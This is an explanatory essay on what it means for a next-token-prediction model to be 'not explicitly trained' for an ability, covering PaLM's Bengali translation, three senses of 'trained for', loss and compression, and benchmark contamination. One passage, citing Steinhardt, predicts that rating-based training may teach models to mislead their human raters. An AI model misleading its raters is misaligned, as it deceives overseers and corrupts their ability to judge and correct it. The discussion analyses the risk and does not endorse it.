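# What "not explicitly trained" can mean for a model trained to predict the next token

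## Next-token prediction and three meanings of "trained for"

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Developers make one by adjusting a neural network over an enormous amount of text until it predicts well. The resulting model can usually also translate, answer questions, do arithmetic and write code. Researchers often call these abilities "emergent" on the grounds that nobody explicitly trained the model for them.

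The phrase "not explicitly trained" is hard to interpret. Nothing in the basic training procedure refers to translation or arithmetic, so one could say that developers trained the model for neither. But the procedure rewards whatever makes text easier to predict, and the ability to translate or add helps with some text. On that view, developers trained the model for both, and for practically everything else it can do.

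The best-known case of the puzzle comes from an April 2023 report on Google's AI work by the American news programme *60 Minutes*. According to the transcript, CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, the narrator said that one Google program had adapted on its own to prompts in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, then said that after very little prompting in Bengali the program could "translate all of Bengali". The claim about training came from the broadcaster, while Manyika's claim was about translation.

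The program was PaLM, a language model that Google had announced the year before. According to BuzzFeed News, Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that Google's paper on PaLM listed Bengali as 0.026% of the training data. Mitchell argued that prompting such a model in Bengali simply draws on the Bengali it already has. The linguist Emily Bender asked what "all of Bengali" meant and how anyone had tested it.

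Bengali's 0.026% share of PaLM's training data still amounts to a lot of text. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023), a study of that data by a team that included two Google researchers, puts the total at 780 billion tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. If the percentage is a share of tokens, the data included about 200 million tokens of Bengali. Even at four tokens to the word, that is fifty million words, or about five hundred novels.

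So the narration was wrong as it stood. Google replied that it had never said otherwise. A spokesman, Jason Post, told BuzzFeed News that Google had trained PaLM to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but had not trained it to translate or answer questions, and that PaLM had learned to do these things "on its own". This claim is narrower and more interesting, and judging it takes some knowledge of what happens in training.

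### Tokens, loss and one training step

A model works with a fixed list of tokens. The list for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, has 201,088 entries. Given the tokens so far, the model produces a probability for every entry on the list, and the probabilities add up to 1. The right answer is the token that came next in the text.

The loss measures how badly the model did. For a text of N tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_N it is

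L = −(1/N) · Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over every position t in the text, and p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to the correct token after seeing all the earlier ones. In words, the loss is the average of minus the log of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers also call it cross-entropy or log-perplexity. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

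On the programme, Manyika explained next-word prediction with the words "peanut butter and", which usually lead to "jelly". Suppose a training text contains that phrase, "jelly" is a single token, and the model gives it a probability of 0.1. The loss on that token is −ln 0.1, or 2.30 nats. If the probability later rises to 0.5, the loss falls to −ln 0.5, or 0.69 nats, and at a probability of 1 it would be zero. One can read 2.30 nats as the uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely tokens, and 0.69 nats as that of a choice between two. A model that spread its probability evenly over all the tokens in OpenAI's list would have a loss of about 12.2 nats.

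Lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) describe a training loop in which the model predicts the next word at each position in a body of text, and gradient descent reduces its prediction error, or loss. For each of the model's adjustable numbers (PaLM had 540 billion), the training software calculates which way and how steeply the loss would change if that number changed. It then shifts every number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Models typically compute a raw score for each token and convert the scores into probabilities. Raising the right token's score lowers the loss at a rate proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so the effect is larger when the prediction was worse. If the right token is "jelly", 1 − p is 0.9 when the model gave it a probability of 0.1, and 0.5 when the model gave it 0.5. A single step usually changes very little,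 but training repeats it over billions or trillions of tokens.

Nobody has to label the text, because the next word in it is the correct answer. Computer scientists call this self-supervised training. Nobody draws up a list of lessons either, so what the model learns depends on what helps it predict the next token. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives examples. Some arithmetic helps a model predict the last word of "The square root of 4 is 2", and the fact that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own* helps it finish a sentence naming the book's author. A model that meets many sentences like "The professor said that he" may also come to associate professors with men, which no developer wanted. The loss depends only on the probability of the next token, so its formula has no separate term for arithmetic, literary history or prejudice.

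For today's models, next-token prediction on a very large body of text is the first and largest stage of training, called pretraining. Developers then train the model further, including through instruction tuning, which uses instructions paired with suitable responses. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) note in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, that newer reasoning models also undergo reinforcement learning. Google's chatbot Bard already relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2023, according to Google Research (2023). The claim that a released model was not trained for some ability therefore covers every stage of training, and evidence about pretraining alone cannot establish it.

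### Three senses, tried on the Bengali case

Did Google train PaLM to translate between Bengali and English? The answer depends on which of three things "trained for" means.

In the objective-level sense, an ability is trained for if having it lowers the loss on the training text. Some web pages give a sentence in Bengali and then the same sentence in English. A model that can translate will put more probability on the right English tokens than a model that cannot, so its loss on them will be lower. By this standard, Google trained PaLM to translate, whether or not anyone there intended it.

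In the data-level sense, an ability is trained for if the training text contains examples of it, or material close enough to count. Google's public account of PaLM's training text was mistaken on this point. In a keynote at Google's 2022 developer conference, its chief executive, Pichai (2022), said that PaLM "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English". Briakou and colleagues used a language tagger to find passages in the training text that mixed English with one of 44 other languages. They then converted the sentences in those passages into vectors, using an encoder that places sentences of similar meaning close together whatever their language, and kept the closest pairs. For Bengali and English they found 43,046 pairs, spread over 16,138 passages. In two cases the label "Bengali:" came before the translation, the format researchers commonly use when they prompt a model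 to translate.

Automatic matching makes mistakes, so some of those pairs will be loose paraphrases or worse, but it is hard to believe that all of them are. The team trained a separate translation system on the French–English pairs they had mined in the same way. Its score on BLEU, a standard 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, was within a point of the score of a system trained on an equal amount of purpose-built translation data. So by the data-level standard, too, Google trained PaLM to translate Bengali.

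It is less clear how much the pairs contributed. Briakou and colleagues trained small versions of PaLM with the detected translations removed. A model with one billion parameters lost 7.4 BLEU points when translating from French, German, Spanish and Italian into English with no examples in the prompt. A model with eight billion lost only two or three points in most comparisons. Neither could translate much from rarer languages such as Bengali, even with the pairs left in, so the experiment is little evidence of how 43,046 Bengali pairs affected a model with 540 billion parameters.

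In the designer-intent sense, an ability is trained for if the developers meant the training to produce it. The answer is the opposite in this sense, because "not trained to translate" is probably true if it means that Google did not set out to teach translation. Post's statement denies intent, and Briakou and colleagues support it by calling what they found "incidental bilingualism", since the translations came in unnoticed with everything else from the web. In consecutive sentences of his 2022 speech, Pichai said that PaLM had seen no parallel sentences and that nobody had explicitly taught it to translate. The data study undermines the first claim but not the second.

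Another part of Pichai's demonstration separates the objective-level sense from the data-level sense better than translation does, because the model was trained for translation in both senses. Google's staff gave PaLM two sample questions in Bengali, with answers in Bengali and English, and then asked it in Bengali about popular pizza toppings in New York City. Pichai chose the question because Bengali text was unlikely to cover it. PaLM answered correctly in Bengali.

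Suppose the training text had nothing in Bengali on the subject and no examples of anyone answering a Bengali question from English sources. An ability to carry facts from one language to the other would still lower the loss. For example, a model could better predict a Bengali newspaper report from New York if it could use facts about the city from English pages. The ability is therefore trained for in the objective-level sense, but it may not be in the data-level sense. The text would contain plenty of Bengali and plenty of English about pizza but no instance of the two being joined, and the definition leaves open whether having them separately is "close enough to count".

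### What researchers mean by "emergent"

An emergence claim here means a statement that a model has an ability it was not explicitly trained for. Each sense of "trained for" gives a different emergence claim, and people who make such claims seldom say which they mean. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), written by two of the researchers who popularised the term, says that models can perform tasks not explicitly included in their training data. Its example is that OpenAI's GPT-3 could multiply two-digit numbers although it was "not explicitly trained to do so". The general statement is about the data, but the example is most plausible as a statement about intent, because worked multiplications are common on the web and GPT-3's training data very likely included some.

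In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Rogers and Luccioni (2024) identified at least four definitions of an "emergent property" in the research literature. Definition 3.1 is a property that a model exhibits despite not being explicitly trained for it. Their example is GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, which an earlier report described as "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". Definition 3.2 is a property that the model learned from its pretraining data. Rogers and Luccioni label it the opposite of 3.1 and remark that "learned properties" would be a simpler name.

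The two remaining definitions use "emergent" in a separate sense, for abilities that are absent in smaller models and appear, often suddenly, in larger ones. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) made this sense standard. It concerns the effect of scale and can be set aside. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) independently made the same distinction in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. They found that some papers use the word for jumps in accuracy with scale, while others use it for whatever a model was not explicitly trained to do, such as legal reasoning, analogies and a feel for numbers. In their view, neither use has much to do with emergence as physicists and biologists understand it.

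Definitions 3.1 and 3.2 are opposites if "trained for" has its data-level sense, since the model either learned the ability from relevant text or did not. They are compatible if it has its designer-intent sense. For example, PaLM's Bengali translation fits both definitions if PaLM learned it at least partly from the stray translations in its data and Google never set out to teach it.

Rogers and Luccioni see that Definition 3.1 is ambiguous and split it. Under Definition 3.5, a property is emergent if the training data contained nothing from which the model could have learned it. This turns the data-level sense into a test, and they argue that no one has yet shown that any ability passes it. Under Definition 3.6, a property can be emergent even if the model was explicitly trained for it, provided that the developers did not know of it. They dismiss this idea because it would make training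 a very expensive way to discover what is on the web. Definition 3.6 is close to the designer-intent sense but does not match it exactly, because developers can be aware of an ability without aiming for it. An engineer who trains a model on text in dozens of languages may well expect it to learn some translation without having set out to produce any.

None of their definitions corresponds to the objective-level sense. That may be because nearly any useful ability lowers the loss somewhere, so very few abilities would count as emergent under that sense. The same fact has also led some writers to the opposite usage. Berti and colleagues report that some call an ability emergent whenever it develops implicitly during next-token pretraining, which would make almost everything a pretrained model can do emergent, including grammar.

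## The view that anything lowering the loss is trained for

On the objective-level view, training a model to complete text includes training it to translate, because translating is one way of completing text. Google's defence of PaLM treated the two as separate, saying that the company had trained the model to complete sentences and that the model had then learned to translate on its own. The best-known argument for the objective-level view comes from *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), in which Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI presented GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3.

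### The argument in the GPT-2 paper

In 2019, developers usually built translation systems with supervised training. They collected English sentences with their French translations and adjusted a model until it gave the right translations a high probability. Radford and colleagues observed that each such example can be written as a single text, with the words "translate to french" followed by the English sentence and then the French one. A reading test can likewise be written as an instruction, a passage, a question and an answer. OpenAI had done something similar with the first GPT model in 2018. According to the Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the researchers tested whether that model could judge the mood of a sentence by checking whether it gave "very positive" or "very negative" the higher probability as a continuation.

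Call the instruction and the English sentence the prompt, and the French sentence the answer. The probability of the whole text is the probability of the prompt times the probability of the answer given the prompt, so

−ln p(prompt, answer) = −ln p(prompt) − ln p(answer | prompt)

Supervised training minimises only the last term, while next-token prediction minimises the whole right-hand side. They therefore use the same loss and differ only in which tokens they count. Radford and colleagues concluded from this that a model with the lowest possible loss on all the text also has the lowest possible loss on the translations.

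That last step needs a reason, because minimising a sum does not usually minimise its parts. For example, (x − 1)² + (x − 3)² is smallest at x = 2, which minimises neither square. A language model might similarly be a little worse at translation than it could have been because it was also trained to predict recipes and court reports.

The reason is an identity from information theory. Let c be the tokens so far, q(x | c) the probability that token x comes next in the training distribution (the probabilities with which different texts occur in training), and p(x | c) the model's probability for x. The expected loss after c is

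−Σₓ q(x | c) ln p(x | c) = −Σₓ q(x | c) ln q(x | c) + Σₓ q(x | c) ln [q(x | c) / p(x | c)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that would remain even for someone who knew the true probabilities. It does not contain p, so no amount of training changes it. The second term is the divergence of the model from the text. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the model's probabilities equal the true ones for every token. (This follows from the fact that ln z is at most z − 1, with equality only when z is 1.)

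The loss on all the text is the average of this expression over every context, weighted by how often each context occurs. A model that matched the true probabilities everywhere would bring every divergence to zero, so the parts of the sum can all be minimized at once, unlike the two squares. A model with the lowest possible loss must therefore have zero divergence in every context that occurs, including those where an English sentence is about to be followed by its French translation.

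Suppose, for example, that after "17 × 24 =" the training text has the correct answer, 408, nine times in ten and the error 398 once in ten, and that each number is a single token. A model that gives each number a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats. A model that gives 408 a probability of 0.9 and 398 a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 0.33 nats, which is the entropy of the text's answers and therefore the minimum. A model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 would be correct more often than the text, but its loss would be higher, at 0.47 nats.

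So a model at the minimum loss imitates its training text faithfully, which is not quite the same as doing the task well. If a supervised dataset contains careful professional translations and the web contains hurried ones, a model at the minimum for web text will produce hurried translations when the prompt looks like the web. Mistakes also tend to occur in recognisable places, such as a schoolchild's homework, and a model that can recognise those places can be right elsewhere without raising its loss. It still has to be able to work out 408 to give it the right probability.

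### Two conditions

The argument is valid, but it holds under conditions that matter a good deal in practice.

The argument applies only to tasks that occur in the training distribution. A context that never occurs there has zero weight in the average loss, so a model could assign any probabilities to the next token in that context without changing its loss.

Training also has to reach the minimum loss, and no real model has reached it. Radford and colleagues wrote that the problem becomes whether one can optimise the loss far enough in practice. In preliminary experiments, they found that large models could learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than under supervised training. GPT-2 would have fitted its training text better with more training. A model close to the minimum may still be poor at any task that takes up little of the text, because a large divergence in a rare context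 adds almost nothing to the average loss.

GPT-2 could translate some French into English, even though its developers had tried to remove every web page that was not in English. A language detector later found only about 10 megabytes of French in the 40-gigabyte dataset. The translations were poor, scoring 11.5 BLEU on French news, while the best systems trained without paired translations scored about 33. Some of the remaining French appeared next to an English version, and being able to read the French made those passages easier to predict.

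### From the minimum to real models

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a rule that does not depend on a model reaching the minimum loss. In *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* (2023), he suggested that if an ability would help lower the training loss, it will probably appear in future models, even if current models show little of it. He was as concerned with later training as with pretraining. For example, when people rate a model's answers, misleading the raters can earn better ratings, so by the same rule we should expect some models to learn to mislead them.

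The GPT-2 argument is a mathematical claim about a minimum of the loss that no real model reaches, while Steinhardt's rule is a prediction about how real models change as their loss falls. The identity gives that prediction some support. Because entropy is fixed, any drop in the loss means the divergence has fallen on some of the text. A model makes the easy reductions early, by learning spelling, common phrases and grammar. Further progress has to come from text it still predicts badly, which is increasingly text that requires knowing something or working something out.

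This is a reason to expect some new abilities as the loss falls, but a much weaker reason to expect any particular one. An ability may be too hard for the network to represent, training may never find it, or using the same capacity for something else may lower the loss more. The word "probably" in Steinhardt's rule has to allow for all three possibilities.

### Prediction as compression

In terms of compression, the objective-level view is that an ability is trained for if it saves space. A good predictor can serve as a file compressor. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains that a token to which the model gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, and that a standard technique called arithmetic coding gets within a couple of bits of the total for a long text. The average number of bits per token is then the loss converted from nats to bits, with one nat equal to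 about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a model that can't read Bengali gives each token of a Bengali sentence's English translation a probability of 0.1, and a model that can read it gives each token 0.5. The second model's loss is about 2.3 bits lower per token, or about 46 bits lower over a twenty-token translation. On the objective-level view, saying that next-token prediction trains for translation means that being able to translate lowers the loss in this way.

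Greene compressed one megabyte of English news from 2026 with gzip, a common compression program, and with models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series, whose weights were a year older than the news. Gzip reduced the text to about 378 kilobytes. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, reduced it to about 100 kilobytes, and one with 14 billion reduced it to about 75. The models could not have memorised articles that did not yet exist, so the savings came from knowledge that carries over from older text, which includes the language, facts about the world and how news stories usually go.

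Memorisation is a problem for the argument if only the loss on the training text matters. A program that stored the entire text and looked up the next token would have zero loss on that text, making it ideal by that standard, but it would have no real abilities.

One answer from compression is to count the size of the program as well as the compressed file. A program that contains a copy of the text then saves no space. Greene notes that the weights of even the smallest Qwen3 model take up 600 megabytes, so it beats zstd, a stronger compressor than gzip, only once there are about 2.88 gigabytes of news to compress.

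The other answer is closer to how developers train language models. Sender and receiver start with identical untrained models. For each batch of text, the sender encodes it with the current model, the receiver decodes it, and both then train on it, so the weights never have to be sent. The total length of the message is the sum of the losses on each batch, measured before the model has trained on that batch. Copying earlier text helps only where later text repeats it. If the model trains on most of its text only once, as is common in pretraining, the running loss falls mainly because of what transfers from one text to another. This is closer to what people mean by an ability, and the objective-level view is strongest when "lowers the loss" means lowering this running loss.

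### OpenAI's loss figures

OpenAI's chief scientist has recently defended a strong version of the view. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the many techniques that developers apply to a model as mostly ways of "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of text. His earlier *An Alien Mind* takes the same view of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, and describes their training as "unlocking" something pretrained models could already do. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) divides the work in much the same way: pretraining gives the model knowledge, and later training gives it access to that knowledge.

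Along with the argument, Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's pretrained models, going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them all on a fixed set of its own computer code, which it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and Pachocki associates the strong cybersecurity and mathematical abilities of recent models with values below 0.8. The latest released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 0.761, according to a Chinese news report on the figures, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The geometric average of the probabilities that a model gave to the correct token therefore rose from about 37% with GPT-3.5 to 47% with GPT-6.2 Astra. This average covers every token of the code, and most tokens in a program are easy to predict, so a small change in it can accompany a large difference in what the models can do.

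Most of the fall is recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the series, leaving out an unreleased internal OpenAI model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend put the speedup at four to ten times. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offered the mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and the gains from two years of accumulated research then appeared at once.

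The numbers themselves call for caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI admits the set of held-out code is small, and that the series may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The loss is an average per token, so it depends on the size of the tokens. If a file takes 1,000 nats to encode, the loss is 0.91 when the tokenizer cuts it into 1,100 tokens and 1.00 when it cuts it into 1,000, although the prediction is equally good. A tokenizer with longer tokens could therefore hide some progress. Greene avoids the problem by counting bits per byte of text instead.

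Even with better measurement, these figures would be limited evidence about the objective-level view, because they show the loss on OpenAI's code and the view concerns the loss on all the training text. Learning Bengali could lower the loss on the training text without changing the loss on the code. A single average loss, on any text, also doesn't show which abilities lowered it.

The sharpest challenge to Pachocki came from Anthropic, a rival developer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Kaplan set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes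 Claude's Loss Curve*, and 机器之心 both report the comparison:

| Model | Log-perplexity of the pretrained model | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without a long chain of thought, and GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, scores ten points higher, as Pachocki would expect. But o1 and o3, which OpenAI trained to reason at length, score 15.5 and 22 points above GPT-4o with practically the same loss. Similarly, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's data but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

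The figures give the loss of the pretrained model, before reinforcement learning begins, so they cannot show whether reinforcement learning created o1's abilities or drew out abilities the pretrained model already had. The figures would be the same in either case, but they do show that two models can be equally good at predicting text and differ a great deal in what they do for a user.

There is also reason to doubt that pretraining fully trains a model for long reasoning. In pretraining, a model has to give its probabilities for each token immediately, without first writing out pages of working. Writing such pages well lowers the loss only on text that contains long working, and people usually publish the solution without the false starts. Reinforcement learning on mathematical problems rewards whatever working leads to the right answer. For a model like o1, then, the objective-level question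 has to cover the reward in later training as well as the loss in pretraining. The answer is still that the model was trained for long reasoning, and much more directly than the GPT-2 argument implies.

### Is the view empty?

A critic could object that this view makes the term "trained for" uninformative, because it would apply to almost every useful ability.

The view does exclude some abilities, such as reporting which parts of the model's own network are active at a given moment. People wrote nearly all of the pretraining text without access to the inside of that network, and most of it before the network existed. No token in that text depends on the network's activity, so being able to describe that activity would not make the text easier to predict. If a model had this ability after pretraining alone, it would not have been trained for it, even in the broadest of the three senses.

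The arithmetic example shows another thing that this view does not count as trained for. Next-token prediction trains a model to work out 408, but not to answer 408 every time, because the model gets a lower loss by reproducing the text's mistakes as often as they occur. The objective can therefore train for an ability without training the model to use it consistently. This is part of why developers train models further after pretraining.

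Other cases depend on how one describes the ability. Suppose somebody invented a board game after the developers had collected the training text. Knowing its rules would not have made any of that text easier to predict, so on the objective-level view the model was not trained to play it. But the web is full of rulebooks followed by examples of play, so being able to follow an unfamiliar game's written rules does help with predicting text. The loss rewards the ability if it is described as "following written rules" but not if it is described as "playing this game". Anyone who says that a model was or was not trained for an ability in this sense should therefore say which text the ability would make easier to predict. One can then check the claim, at least roughly, by comparing how well models with and without the ability predict that text.

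The view also covers some abilities that no model may ever have. Leaked password lists sometimes give a password next to its hash, a scrambled version designed so that nobody can recover the original. A model that could undo the scrambling would predict those lists much better, so on this view next-token prediction trains for that too. An ability is trained for in this sense if there was an incentive to learn it, whether or not the model did.

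So it is wrong to call the view empty in general, but the criticism is partly fair given how people would actually use it. People make emergence claims about abilities such as translation, arithmetic and coding, and on the objective-level view all of these are trained for. That is enough to correct anyone who thinks such abilities have nothing to do with the training. But the view doesn't distinguish between GPT-2, which had about ten megabytes of French to learn from, most of it left in by accident, and PaLM, which had tens of thousands of Bengali sentences paired with English ones.

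## The view that the training text decides

On the data-level view, the contents of the training text determine whether developers trained a model for an ability, so this view does distinguish between GPT-2's French and PaLM's Bengali. It is attractive because somebody can search the text.

### The burden of proof

Rogers and Luccioni make the best case for this view. Their test for an untrained ability, that nothing in the training text could have been the basis for it, is very hard to apply. Outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models because they don't have the training text. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, found that most models lack public figures even for something much simpler to measure, how much of a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) also occurs in the training data. Anyone can search the training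 text of open models, but in 2024 researchers had no method for working out how much evidence, or what kind, lay behind a given answer. That is why, in Rogers and Luccioni's view, no ability had yet passed the test.

Everyone agrees that models learn a great deal from their training text, so Rogers and Luccioni treat learning from data as the default explanation and put the burden of proof on anyone who says that an ability came about in some other way. They also cite a finding that ChatGPT and GPT-4 did better on older benchmarks than on newly released ones, as one would expect if some of the older questions were in the training data.

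According to Berti and colleagues, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell have a related reason for wanting evidence that a network has reorganised internally, as well as evidence of what it can do. In physics, complex structure can arise from simple parts that follow simple rules, so the structure can't have been in the parts. A language model is trained on text that is already complex, so an impressive answer may only reproduce structure from that text.

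The argument places the burden of proof correctly but leaves open what evidence would meet it. Even people who call an ability emergent accept that it came from the data in one sense, since a network trained on no text can't do anything. The disagreement is about whether the text contained the ability or only material from which training could build it. The phrase "could have been the basis for" covers both possibilities. Researchers have since tried to tell them apart by removing examples from the training text or tracing answers back to it, but any such attempt requires deciding what counts as an example.

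### How much of an ability the text contains

Three-digit addition shows how many answers are possible. Suppose the test item is 345 + 678.

| What the training text might contain | Example |
|---|---|
| The test item itself | "345 + 678 = 1023" |
| The same task in the same format | "212 + 459 = 671" |
| The same task in other words | "The school had 212 pupils and took in 459 more, which made 671." |
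| Its component skills | "5 + 8 = 13", and a page on how to carry the one |
| Text from which it could only be inferred | "The two villages, with 345 and 678 people, merged and so passed the thousand needed for a town council." |

The classic case is GPT-3, which answered 34.2% of three-digit additions correctly with no examples in the prompt and 80.4% with a few, according to *a survey on GPT-3* (2022). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on the model, reports a search of the training text for the test problems, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus". A complete list of three-digit sums could easily have been on the web, since it would cover 810,000 ordered pairs and take up only about 13 megabytes. OpenAI found few of the problems and concluded that GPT-3 had probably not memorised the answers.

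*Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022) replied that such searches are insufficient. They miss the school with 671 pupils and any subtler dependence on the text. The study found that models did arithmetic significantly better on numbers more common in the pretraining data, which would be odd if the models had applied the same procedure to all numbers.

If only the test item itself counts, a model whose training text included 345 + 678 but not 345 + 679 was trained for the first sum and not the second. Most sentences people ask a model to translate are not in its training text, so by this standard nearly every translation would be untrained, as would nearly every other answer. Including the test item in the training text also doesn't guarantee the ability. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* describes small models pretrained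 on web text with added copies of a mathematics test. The models scored higher on the test, but through superficial memorisation.

The next two rows of the table are closest to what people ordinarily mean by examples. They differ because a model that can use a piece of knowledge in one format can't always use it in another. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) followed one model through pretraining and recorded when it could use the same facts in different formats. The model could typically complete a sentence with a fact after 70,000 training steps and choose the fact from a list after 99,000. It could verify a statement of the fact only in a later stage of pretraining.

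When the training text covers only a task's component skills, whether the model was explicitly trained on the task starts to depend on the model as well as the text. A page on carrying and a table of single-digit sums contain everything a patient reader needs for three-digit addition, but a given network may or may not combine them.

Text from which a model could only infer addition may not look like arithmetic. In *a geometric calculator*, the interpretability company Goodfire explains that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, finds the month six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. Addition can therefore help a model predict the next token in a sentence about a postponed appointment, even if the sentence contains no digits or plus signs.

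If that much is enough, the data-level view becomes the objective-level one. The sentence about the villages bears on addition because a model that can add will give "thousand" a higher probability, which is what it means for addition to lower the loss on that sentence. One might infer an ability from any text that the ability makes easier to predict, so all such text would count as examples. Rogers and Luccioni's phrase "could have been the basis for" is easiest to read as including all of it, which is partly why no one has been able to meet their demand.

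So this is worth holding as a separate view only if the line falls in the middle rows, and the useful evidence is about how much difference those rows make.

### Whether a new test is new

Rogers and Luccioni warn that writing new test questions may not show whether a model has really learned a skill such as addition, because a new question can closely resemble something in the training text. They cite a study of three question-answering benchmarks in which about 30% of the test questions had near-duplicates in the benchmark's own training set. Those training sets are tiny compared with the text used to train a language model. They add that thousands of researchers had typed their trickiest questions into OpenAI's systems when the company could use such material for training by default.

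In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tested this suspicion on Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. They looked for "semantic duplicates", training items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They converted 1% of the pretraining text and all of the later training data into vectors, selected the items closest to each test question, and had another language model judge whether they were duplicates. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems from Codeforces, a programming-competition site.

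Ordinary checks miss nearly all of these duplicates. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for runs of 13 words that appeared in both a test question and the training text. Spiesberger and colleagues found that this method would have removed about 6% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP ones.

They then measured how much such duplicates help. They trained Olmo 3 on reworked versions of half the puzzles in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories. Accuracy on that half rose from 66% to about 86%, and it rose by just as much on the other half, although the extra training included no version of those puzzles. Training on the texts closest to MuSR in the vector search, which were not duplicates, hardly changed the scores. Neither memorised answers nor a similar topic can explain the gain, so it came from practice at the same kind of task.

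It is less clear how much such practice helps on other tasks. Accuracy on a related set of detective puzzles stayed at about 28%, but the model was close to guessing on those, so the test could have missed some improvement. Practice on reworded Python exercises also raised the score on a different coding benchmark from 55% to 67%. A correct answer to a new question in a familiar style is therefore weak evidence that an ability goes beyond the training text, though familiar material can also help with questions in other styles.

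Some developers now search by meaning as well as by wording. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test questions, using exact matches, a search for near-duplicates and a judgement of meaning. This is practical for a few thousand tasks in later training, but trillions of tokens of pretraining text are much harder to search this way. Even Spiesberger and colleagues covered only a hundredth of Olmo 3's pretraining text.

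### Giving every model the same practice

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) leave the training text alone and ask what happens when all models get the same examples. By "training on the test task" they mean using knowledge of a test during training without including the test questions. For instance, a developer might add question-and-answer exercises to the pretraining text, or choose the mix of text that gives the best benchmark scores. The researchers regard this practice as acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

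They tested 56 pretrained models on two benchmarks that were prominent at the time: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems. They compared models from before November 2023 with later ones, because from about then developers' reports begin to mention such practices. To allow for size and length of training, they fitted the equation

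A = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here A is a model's accuracy, r is the score from guessing, C is the amount of pretraining computation, and c marks where models start to beat guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the advantage of newer models for the same computation. This advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model on the same practice material before testing it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on both tests. The older models gained far more from the practice, and some rose from chance-level to respectable scores.

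Even after heavy practice, models with more pretraining still beat those with less, so the procedure does not hide all real differences between models. The team also tested the procedure on a gap whose cause they knew. They gave practice to copies of the older models, which put the copies 9 and 22 points ahead of the originals, a lead much like that of the newer models. Further practice for both the copies and the originals then closed the gap.

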